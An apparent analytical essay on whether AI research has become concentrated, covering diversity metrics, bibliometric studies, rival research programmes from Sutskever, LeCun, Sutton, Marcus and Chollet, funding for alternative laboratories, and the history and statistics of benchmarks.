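Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. One measure of it is entropy, which Evans and colleagues' formula uses. Another is the sum of the squares of each topic's share of papers, which rises as the field becomes more concentrated. Weitzman diversity depends only on how different the topics are, so a topic with a handful of papers counts as much as one with thousands. It is the total branch length of a tree that places similar topics on neighbouring branches. Rao-Stirling diversity uses both shares and distances. It multiplies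 the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results, counting each pair in both orders.

If a field is split equally between two topics at a distance of 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical, its Rao-Stirling diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. If one topic grows to 90% of the field, diversity falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.144.

| Measure | Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 | Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 |
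|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared shares | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Weitzman diversity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.40 | 0.144 |

If each paper has one topic, Rao-Stirling diversity is the average distance between the topics of two papers drawn at random. Weitzman diversity is more useful for judging whether a field still has alternatives to fall back on. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the connections in a neural network to reduce its errors, had few practical successes for decades, and a measure weighted by papers, such as Rao-Stirling, would have given it little importance.

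For AI as a whole, Klinger and colleagues found that balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew and levelled off earlier. The results were broadly similar when they changed the definition of an AI paper, used another topic model, or sampled 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, though some versions showed signs of decline. "Stagnation" is a fairer summary than "narrowing", but it is still surprising in a field that was growing so fast.

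Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, place the turn at a different time. They sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers were spread across them. The coefficient is 0 when all topics have equal shares and approaches 1 when one topic has all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, so AI research became more concentrated in the same years when Klinger and colleagues found growing diversity.

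The studies may conflict because their papers came from different sources. Zhou and colleagues used established journals and conferences, including journals with many papers on older techniques such as fuzzy logic and expert systems. Klinger and colleagues used a preprint server that few AI researchers used at first, and 94% of their AI papers date from after 2012. As more groups began posting there, the collection would have become more varied even if the field had not. Drawing 1,000 papers from every year does not correct for this, because the mix of researchers posting papers can still change. The journals and conferences are therefore probably the better guide for the early 2010s.

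The newest figures cover computer science as a whole. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, drew random pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025 and measured how much their words and technical terms differed, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). Among about 440,000 computer science papers, the average difference fell at a nearly constant rate, while in physics and mathematics it hardly changed. They attribute the fall to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI.

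This is good evidence that computer science has become more concentrated, but weaker evidence that AI has. If AI papers make up a growing share of computer science, two random papers are more likely to both be about AI, and the average distance between papers falls even if AI is as varied as before. Standard wording and layout may also make papers appear more similar. Health and life sciences also appeared to be losing diversity, but most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about publication details, licences and contributors' roles. They report no such correction for computer science, although they found that the share of its papers following a standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19%.

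### Companies and universities

Companies took part in about 10% of the AI research that Klinger and colleagues studied, ten times their share of other research on the server. To test whether company research was narrower, they compared random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and repeated this 30 times. Company research was less diverse on every measure. Because the samples were equal in size, this comparison avoids the problem with the physics and sociology figures.

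They also compared 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020, allowing for how much each published, but this evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest. Of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, 13 were less than twice their standard error (a measure of uncertainty), the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nine of the 18 also adjust separately for each organisation, which should leave nothing for company status to explain, because a company remains a company throughout. Of the other nine, two reach the threshold.

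Universities also varied. Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among the organisations with the narrowest research relative to their output, although the margins of error are wide. They are also among the companies' most frequent partners, and 60% of company papers had a co-author at an educational institution. Many research teams are therefore both corporate and academic.

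Companies may affect the field more than their share of papers suggests. Papers with a company author averaged about 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. Klinger and colleagues still found that company papers received about twice as many citations after adjusting for publication year, number of institutions and topic. Other researchers may be following the companies' lead, or the companies may employ people whose work would be highly cited wherever they worked.

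### Language models since 2022

Language models have made the concentration much easier to see. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also grew, so shares are more informative. The share of papers on language models rose from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. The share on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from almost nothing before 2021 to about 11% in 2025. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, grew steadily.

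Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict such surges. They settled on four warning signs using data from 2017 to 2021, then tested them on the surges of 2023 to 2025. The signs identified 63% of the surges, but only 27% of the flagged topics surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. The signs therefore predict what researchers will write about better than chance, but they do not predict technical advances, which may come earlier. Papers on diffusion models, for example, rose sharply in 2022, two years after a central paper on the technique appeared.

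How concentrated the field looks depends on what counts as a paper about language models. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) puts their share above 60% by 2024 at the main conferences on language processing, including ACL. Khanbayov and Kurban applied the specific label "large language models" to 447 ACL papers from 2025, about 10% of that year's total. A collapse in interest between the two years is not a plausible explanation for the gap. A paper on translation that uses a language model as a tool may count under one definition but not the other. If most papers are of this kind, researchers share a method but their questions may be as varied as before.

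*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* also found very few papers on language models at theoretical computer science conferences. One would expect this if researchers had adopted language models without an agreed explanation of how they work, though theorists may also publish such work elsewhere.

Some analysts take stabilising topic shares as a sign that a field is becoming more coherent, but growth in the number of papers can also make the shares steadier. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, reports that topic shares were volatile until the second quarter of 2023 and then stabilised, and interprets this as "a shift toward a more coherent field". The number of papers rose sharply at the same time, and shares vary more by chance when there are fewer papers. If a topic's true share is 20%, its share in a batch of 20 papers will typically be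 off by about nine percentage points, compared with about one in a batch of 2,000. The shares would therefore have become steadier even if researchers' interests had not changed.

Since 2022, the use of language models to help write papers has also complicated these measurements. According to *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), papers written with such help each cover fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts are closer to the typical language of those topics. An analyst could mistake this for growing agreement among researchers. But it cannot explain most of the fall in diversity in computer science. Bekkerman and colleagues found that this fall began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021, although the vocabulary that language models favour spread fastest in that discipline.

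### Rival camps in citation networks

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed using citations to look for disagreement among scientists. They treated the papers on a disputed question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, as a network linked by citations. If the scientists are divided, the network should split into groups of papers that mostly cite others in the same group. As the scientists come to agree, those divisions should weaken.

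The usual measure of such a split is modularity, the share of citations that stay within a group minus the share expected by chance. If two groups are equally large and authors ignore them when citing, about half of citations will stay within a group. If 90% do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If that share falls to 60%, modularity is 0.1, and the groups have nearly merged.

Shwed and Bearman found that divisions lost importance on questions whose answers scientists now regard as fact, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. Their method doesn't need an expert to judge who is right. In a reply to critics, *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, they describe three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raised new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cycle, returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat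 because scientists were responding to outside criticism that had no bearing on the science.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark object in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats every citation as a sign of agreement and a lack of citations as disagreement. Researchers also cite papers to attack them, and leave many papers uncited because they work on something else. In AI, two camps that argue fiercely in print could therefore look united, while specialists in robotics and translation could appear to disagree.

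The method also needs a clear question with its own literature, such as "does smoking cause cancer?" rather than "how does intelligence work?" Evans and colleagues note that Shwed and Bearman did not intend it for whole disciplines, where some harmless disagreement is normal. In AI, it might suit a narrower dispute, such as whether language models reason or only imitate reasoning. Finding the spiral pattern there would be better evidence of progress towards agreement than any count of topics.

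### Hardware, money and fashion

Many researchers may adopt the same approach because the evidence has convinced them that it is right, or because it suits their equipment, attracts funding, or is what everyone else is doing. Their papers would look much the same whatever the reason.

Hardware clearly played a part in AI's development. Many of the central ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. By then, engineers had developed graphics processors for video games, and these chips happened to suit neural networks. Klinger and colleagues borrow the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds partly because suitable machines, software and data exist. Success then brought investment, which paid for more data and machines and made the approach harder to compete with. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of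 AI research?* adds that other techniques might have prevailed without these chips.

Commercial interests reinforce this. Large technology companies already own the data and computers that deep learning needs, and they can use the results in search, advertising and recommendations. Their research leaned towards language, vision and computing infrastructure, while universities did more work on health and on the ethical and legal aspects of AI. An academic who wants access to a company's computers has reason to choose a topic the company cares about, whatever she thinks of its long-term promise.

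Researchers can follow a fashion for rational reasons. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between a dominant technology and a weaker alternative. Each does better by working on the dominant one, even though society would benefit if some worked on the alternative, because those who did would receive little of that benefit. Every researcher in such a field could privately believe that it is too narrow. Something like this may be true of AI, since most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, even as much of the work at conferences was on language models.

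A field's size may also matter. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider two explanations for why citations concentrate on a few works. The field may have too many papers, or it may have explored several directions when it was young, found a fruitful one and grown as a result. They consider the second explanation a serious alternative, and it is close to Kuhn's account of how a science matures.

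Concentration can also be efficient. The OECD essay concedes that researchers may be avoiding dead ends, and Klinger and colleagues admit that some diversity may come from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. One could test whether researchers chose an approach because of the evidence or because it suited the available hardware by seeing what they do when new chips or funding make another approach affordable. Those who had followed the hardware would switch, while those convinced by the evidence would mostly stay.

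None of these statistics cover laboratories' unpublished work. Klinger and colleagues expected the missing work to be mostly applied and thought that including it would have made AI research look narrower. That was a reasonable guess for papers posted up to 2020, but it is less safe now that the leading companies publish less at the main conferences, because the missing work may include the methods behind their best systems. The companies might all be using nearly the same methods, in which case agreement on methods is greater than it appears from the papers. They might also be testing alternatives in private, including ones that academics gave up on for lack of computing power. It is impossible to tell from published papers which is true. Those papers are also a poor record of failed experiments, which makes it harder to tell whether researchers abandoned an approach because it did not work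 or because nobody funded it.

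## How deeply today's competing approaches differ

Counting competing approaches, like counting topics, gives every difference equal weight. Two laboratories with different network designs can still share data, code and staff, but a laboratory that wants to replace neural networks can use much less of their work. The depth of a disagreement therefore depends on how much existing work would become useless if the dissenters were right.

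### Five levels of disagreement

From the shallowest to the deepest, the current disputes fall at roughly five levels.

- Architecture is the pattern of connections between a network's units. Most language models use the transformer, a design that weighs each word in a passage against the words around it.
- The training objective is the quantity that training tries to improve, such as the accuracy of the network's guess at the next word.
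- The source of data may be text that people have written, recordings from cameras, or the system's own attempts at a task.
- Some researchers think a network also needs explicit symbols, such as written rules or programs, or a search procedure that tries out many possibilities.
- A few doubt that neural networks are the right basis at all.

A laboratory can change its model's architecture and retrain on the same data, but if it gives up neural networks it also gives up most of its software. Ranking changes by how disruptive they are is approximate in the middle, where a new source of data can be more disruptive than a new objective.

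### More reinforcement learning, or new ideas

Developers of today's leading language models train them in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a score. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI executive, uses the same two stages. The company attributes its latest gains to "more efficient pre-training and a large, unified RL run", according to the Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The run included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks.

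People who back this approach think it mostly needs more computation and a wider range of tasks. Their view would be weaker if models kept improving at the tasks they trained on but stopped improving at others.

Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks something like this is already visible. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described models that do well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix a first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that companies, perhaps without meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less successful career than a classmate who did nearly as well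 after 100 hours.

Sutskever therefore thinks the field lacks a principle of generalisation, which is the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar cases. He doesn't think evolution can fully explain why people generalise better. Evolution may have prepared us to see and walk, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped. This argument is suggestive at best, because older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, may help with the newer skills.

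Sutskever's proposals stay close to the dominant approach. One is to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. Without one, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and training applies that score to every step. If one wrong step ruins a 1,000-step attempt, the other 999 steps get the same low score. When Patel suggested that value functions might be hard to learn, Sutskever told him this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

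Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research ideas now matter again. He doubts that making models a hundred times larger would transform everything, so it would be evidence against his view if this happened without any new principle. His forecast is harder to test. He expects the current approach to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", and expects systems that learn as well as people in 5 to 20 years. Pre-training still matters to at least one leading company. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has offered the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text, as a way to track progress.

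### What to predict, and from what data

Yann LeCun disagrees with the dominant approach about both the objective and the data. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models" because he considers language models a dead end. According to Fortune (2025), he means systems that understand physics, have lasting memory and plan complex actions. His company is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI).

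In a statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company says that predicting what comes next has been "astonishingly successful" for language but works poorly on data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable. For example, if a network has to predict the next image from a camera facing a tree-lined road, it is penalised for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, and there are thousands of leaves but only one oncoming car. AMI's systems instead predict an abstract summary of what the camera will see, which can include the car and leave out the leaves. Designers have to prevent the network from giving every image the same summary, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

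LeCun still trains neural networks to predict, and he accepts that language models do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. According to IT之家's *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, although any teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Sutskever had already given Patel a partial answer. He said that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, so a teenager's few hours of practice build on good vision already in place.

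LeCun would be wrong if someone extended a language model, or a system that predicts whole images, until it could drive anywhere or do housework in an unfamiliar home. Predicting whole images already works in simpler settings. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* describes MIRA, a model trained on 10,000 hours of the video game Rocket League. It simulates a four-player match in real time at 20 images a second and responds to the players' keystrokes. But a game is far more predictable than a street, so MIRA's success is weak evidence against AMI's objection.

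Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, objects mainly to learning from a fixed collection of data. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, covered by The Tech (2026), he argued that systems should keep learning from their own experience while in use. He has called large-scale pre-training a "dead end" for superintelligence.

The abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes his proposed design, OaK, as a reinforcement learning system that also learns a model of its world and uses it to plan. Every part keeps learning, and each weight, or connection strength, has its own step size, which the system also learns. The step size determines how far a weight moves in response to an error. If the error signal is 2, a step size of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.2, while a step size of 0.001 moves it by 0.002. Weights that hold settled knowledge could therefore stay almost fixed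 while others change quickly, which could help the system learn new things without losing what it already knows.

Sutton's disagreement with the mainstream goes deeper than LeCun's. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. But OaK still has learned weights, and companies already use rewards to train language models. According to the episode notes on Podfriend, Patel has suggested to him that a language model could be the foundation for a system that learns from experience. If a pre-trained model could learn new jobs after its release and keep what it had learned, Sutton's case against pre-training would be much weaker.

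Sutton has also argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it imitates and cannot evaluate its own output. Zvi notes in *AI #190* that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in October 2026. If they hold up, they are evidence against Sutton's claim. He could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a proof can be checked and a system can learn from the result. That would be a fair defence of reinforcement learning, but if the system that found the proofs began as a language model, it would not defend the view that language models are a dead end.

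### Programs, rules and search

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI systems need explicit symbols as well as neural networks. He thinks people should program some of the rules of the world into these systems (Marketplace, 2025). He wants neural networks to recognise patterns and symbolic methods to plan and reason, a combination called neurosymbolic AI. He does not reject deep learning, and describes language models as one form of it.

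In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites an experiment in which Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University compared a neurosymbolic system with two models that extend language models to control robots. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack one block at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the better neural model 34%. With four blocks, a version none of them had trained on, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely.

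Marcus takes this as evidence that hybrids generalise better, but longer puzzles also give a system more chances to make a mistake. Moving a full stack takes at least 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If every move is equally likely to succeed and one error ruins the attempt, the success rate per move is the seventh root of the three-block success rate. Raising that to the fifteenth power gives the expected success rate for four blocks.

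| System | Three blocks | Implied success per move | Expected with four blocks | Actual with four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic | 95% | 99.3% | 90% | 78% |
| Best neural model | 34% | 85.7% | 10% | 0% |

Accumulated errors would explain most of the neural model's drop in performance, though both systems did somewhat worse than accumulated errors alone would predict. The evidence that the hybrid generalises better is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes fewer errors. Marcus also notes that Duggan and colleagues built their system for this purpose, and he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point and "not a panacea".

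A purely neural system that solved ever longer puzzles without losing accuracy would be evidence against Marcus's position. This is becoming hard to test, because language models can now write and run programs. Marcus counts that in his favour, as shown by the title of a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (copied on the personal site Neon Vagabond). He has a point, since a program is made of explicit symbols. But if any model that runs code is neurosymbolic, almost no success by a language model could be evidence against his position. Belle and Marcus (2026) themselves call the approach a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

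François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles used to test AI reasoning, has moved further from the mainstream. His company, Ndea, works on program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that explains a set of examples. Given 2, 4, 8, 16, the search might find the rule "double the last number", which also gives the thousandth term. A network that had only fitted a curve to the four numbers would be unlikely to get that term right.

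Program synthesis is difficult because there are so many possible programs to search. With 10 building blocks to choose from at each step, there are 100,000 five-step programs and 10 billion ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice to two promising blocks at each step, only 1,024 ten-step programs would remain. Chollet originally planned to use neural networks this way, and in its founding statement Ndea named merging deep learning with program synthesis as its first goal.

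By April 2026, he was calling the company's work "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", in a podcast quoted by Ndea. The plan is to replace a network's many weights with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, found by what he calls "symbolic descent". According to Summify's summary of the podcast, he expects such models to need much less data, and he accepts that language models are producing progress, though perhaps not by the best route.

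The name recalls gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Programs are harder to improve this way because changing one symbol can change the whole output. If Ndea can't find a way to search large sets of programs, its approach will remain limited to small problems. There would also be much less reason to pursue an alternative if a language model could learn new kinds of puzzle from as few examples as a person needs.

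### Is there a common core?

The table compares the six positions at each level.

| Position | Architecture | Objective | Data | Symbols and search | Neural networks as the basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with reinforcement learning | Mostly transformers | Predict the next word, then earn rewards | Human text, then graded attempts | Optional tools | Yes |
| Sutskever | Undisclosed | Better generalisation | Learning continues after release | No stated need | Yes |
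| LeCun | Networks that summarise and predict | Predict abstract summaries | Video and other sensor data | Planning with learned predictions | Yes |
| Sutton | OaK | Earn rewards | The system's own experience | Planning with a learned model | Yes, after a thorough reworking |
| Marcus | Networks joined to symbolic parts | No single view | No single view | Essential, and partly written by people | As one part |
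| Chollet | Short programs | Find the shortest explanation | Few examples | Essential | A guide in 2025, something to replace in 2026 |

In Lakatos's terms, a plausible hard core for current AI is the assumption that intelligent behaviour comes from training large neural networks. Sutskever, LeCun and the companies building language models accept this but disagree about the training objective and the data, which belong to the protective belt. Sutton is a borderline case because he keeps learned weights but wants to rework how they learn. Marcus disputes part of the core. Chollet now rejects the core, although he and Sutton agree that a system should learn its knowledge instead of having people write it in.

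How deeply today's approaches differ depends on how an analyst words the core assumption. "Systems should learn from data" would include Chollet and only partly include Marcus, while "pre-train on human text" would exclude Sutton and make LeCun's disagreement fundamental. The best way to identify the core is probably to look at what people refuse to change when results disappoint them. Language-model companies added reinforcement learning without giving up neural networks, so pre-training alone was not their core.

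Lakatos would also ask whether each side predicts anything new. Critics who say after every success that the task suited language models all along are only adjusting the protective belt of assumptions around their core claim, and so are companies that answer every failure by promising a larger model. LeCun's examples of driving and household robots are useful because he has named them before anyone has succeeded at them.

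### Money and people behind the alternatives

SSI has by far the most money. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that it has raised $7 billion in total. Sutskever had mentioned $3 billion in late 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia invested the following July. The companies did not disclose the amount, but The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites a report of several billion dollars, based on an unnamed source. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Sutskever had said earlier that SSI had enough computing power to test its ideas, but scaling up the ones that work takes more.

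Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI sought about $586 million and raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. General Intuition, which helped develop MIRA, has raised more than $650 million in a year. Fortune (2026) describes several other young laboratories looking for ways to make systems learn continually. They include Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million, and companies founded by Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind.

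The four known sums come to about $8.7 billion. Patel cites public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments in 2025, so the alternatives have raised roughly what OpenAI would spend on experiments in a year and a half. SSI accounts for 80% of the total and has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how different its approach is. If the rumour in Globes is right and SSI's first product is a language model, the money behind clear alternatives is closer to $1.7 billion.

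Nvidia has invested in SSI, AMI and Thinking Machines. It profits from any approach that needs a lot of chips, so its investments are weak evidence about which approach will work. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, hopes to run an AI agent on 20 watts, which gives Nvidia less reason to fund it.

### One paradigm or several schools

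The differences may be healthy variety, since most of these people share tools and training, and many have worked at the same few companies. Their proposals can also be combined. A language model could use value functions, learn on the job, plan with a world model and call a symbolic solver. Sutskever expects companies to converge on a technical approach eventually, and complains that scaling left the industry with "more companies than ideas". If he is right, a few billion dollars for alternatives adds variety to a field that had become too uniform, and doesn't mean the field is fragmenting. The founders may also exaggerate their differences, since investors have little reason to fund a small company that does what OpenAI already does.

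One argument that the field is fragmented is that each critic names a different missing ingredient and a different test of success. LeCun points to driving, Sutton to discovery and Marcus to reliable planning. Shared terms can also mislead, since a "world model" can be a predictor of abstract summaries, a simulated video game or a set of rules that people have partly written. Secrecy makes the fragmentation worse, because researchers cannot build on work they haven't seen. Sutskever declined to tell Patel how he thinks generalisation could be improved, and ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a report that AMI and similar companies disclose little about their progress.

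The case for variety is stronger for methods, since nearly all the known money goes to people who train neural networks. The field looks fragmented on principles, because even researchers who share those methods don't agree on why networks generalise worse than people do. Five famous critics are also a poor sample of a field of many thousands of researchers, and the best evidence will come from what others do if one of these alternatives succeeds. Sutskever expects rivals to learn from a successful release that something different is possible, but not how it works. If they then reproduce the method and build on it, as they did with earlier advances in language models, the alternatives will have been part of the same paradigm.

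## Benchmarks as agreement without shared theory

Researchers who disagree about why a method works can still agree that it works if they accept the same test. In AI, that test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

In a benchmark for naming the object in a photograph, the organisers label a large collection of photographs, publish most of them with their labels, and keep the rest hidden as test data. Anyone may enter a system built by any method. The organisers run each system on the hidden photographs and publish a ranking by the share labelled correctly. If the test photographs were published with their labels, a program could get a perfect score by storing them all, even though it could only guess at new ones.

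Benchmark entrants don't have to explain their systems or convince a reviewer that their theory is sound. Two researchers who disagree on the definition of intelligence can both see that one system scored 90% and another 80%.

### From rival schools to a scoreboard

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that this procedure made AI research both fast and narrow. They draw on archives, a statistical study of published papers, and interviews with 45 people from universities, companies and government, including officials who had introduced formal testing.

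By one account, AI researchers before 1987 had many theories of intelligence and no agreed way to choose between them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, gave leading groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT grants of two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history the agency commissioned, when researchers presented their work, the managers looked for signs of nervousness and watched how other grant-holders reacted.

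Funders lost patience in the 1980s, when AI products failed to live up to their publicity. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed funding speech recognition by contest. Teams would build systems to transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which calculates the words most likely to have produced the sounds in a recording. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's system surprised everyone by winning narrowly, and the next year it won easily against a larger field.

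Counting correct words is a crude measure, since a mistake in a trivial word counts as much as one that reverses the meaning of a sentence. The contest still produced agreement where years of argument had not, because the teams had accepted the measure before they saw the results. They agreed only on which system transcribed more words correctly, and whether people use rules to understand speech remained an open question.

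Benchmarks then spread to other parts of AI, and for more than two decades they coexisted with a variety of methods. Several types of method scored about equally well, and reviewers also cared about other qualities, such as how much data a method needed. That changed after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches. They estimated how quickly new papers on each approach appeared and looked for statistically significant shifts in that rate. Deep learning papers surged in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed flat and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field.

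Flat output is weaker evidence of displacement than falling output would be, because specialists in the older methods may have carried on as before while newcomers chose deep learning. The finding also concerns methods, so it is consistent with Klinger and colleagues' finding that topics became more diverse in the years after 2012.

Benchmarks alone cannot explain the monoculture, since researchers had used them for 25 years without one. Koch and Peterson also credit graphics chips, large datasets and investment by technology companies, all of which favoured neural networks. Their revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that reviewers found it increasingly hard to judge them any other way. This explanation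 is more plausible than blaming benchmarks alone, but it is hard to test because it rests on the history of a single field.

### Why public tests worked

Statisticians would have advised against the way researchers used benchmarks. They recommend locking test data away, because people who repeatedly see their results will keep whatever changes happen to raise the score. Suppose 100 teams enter systems with a true accuracy of 80% in a test of 1,000 questions. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points, so if the teams' luck is independent, the best score will be about 83%, even though the winning system is no better than the others.

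Researchers put their test data online for anyone to use. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Researchers found that the order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matched their order on the much larger ImageNet, although such heavy reuse of the same test data ought to make the rankings worthless. ImageNet rankings also carried over to many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it, the ranking was the same.

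The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets, and Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. One reason may be that competing systems answer the same questions. An easy test raises every score, but the comparison depends only on the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose two systems with about 80% accuracy differ on 60 of 1,000 questions, and one of them is right on 40 of those 60. Its lead is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. If each system had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.8, and the lead could easily have been due to chance.

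The statistician David Donoho gives more credit to sharing. As Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, he attributes fast progress to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share data and code and compete on a common task. Anyone can download the leading system, change one part and see whether the score improves, without needing to trust or even contact its builders.

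Many of today's leading models still compete on benchmarks, but without the sharing that used to accompany the competition. DARPA required contestants to share their methods, whereas Koch and Peterson note that OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code after GPT-3 in 2020. Companies that publish their trained models restore some of this sharing. If Donoho is right, a ranking without shared code should speed up research much less than the same ranking did in the 2010s.

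A few institutions have also strongly influenced what the tests measure. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, examines how researchers use datasets. In an AIhub interview about the study, they say that around 12 of some 400 institutions created the datasets that account for at least half of all usage. Many papers also used datasets made for a different task. Sharing a few datasets makes results easy to compare, but any bias in them can affect much of the field. It also suggests that researchers agree on standards partly out of convenience, since using a familiar dataset takes less work than defending a new one.

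### Tests for language models

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models will prove as reliable. These models train on much of the web, which may include the test. Some models are now so capable that people struggle to grade them, and using other models as judges introduces bias. Developers also compare language models on many tasks at once, and every way of combining several rankings into one has flaws. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Adding a weaker model, C, can reverse that order. If C comes last on the three tasks A wins and second on the other two, A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads.

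| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders.

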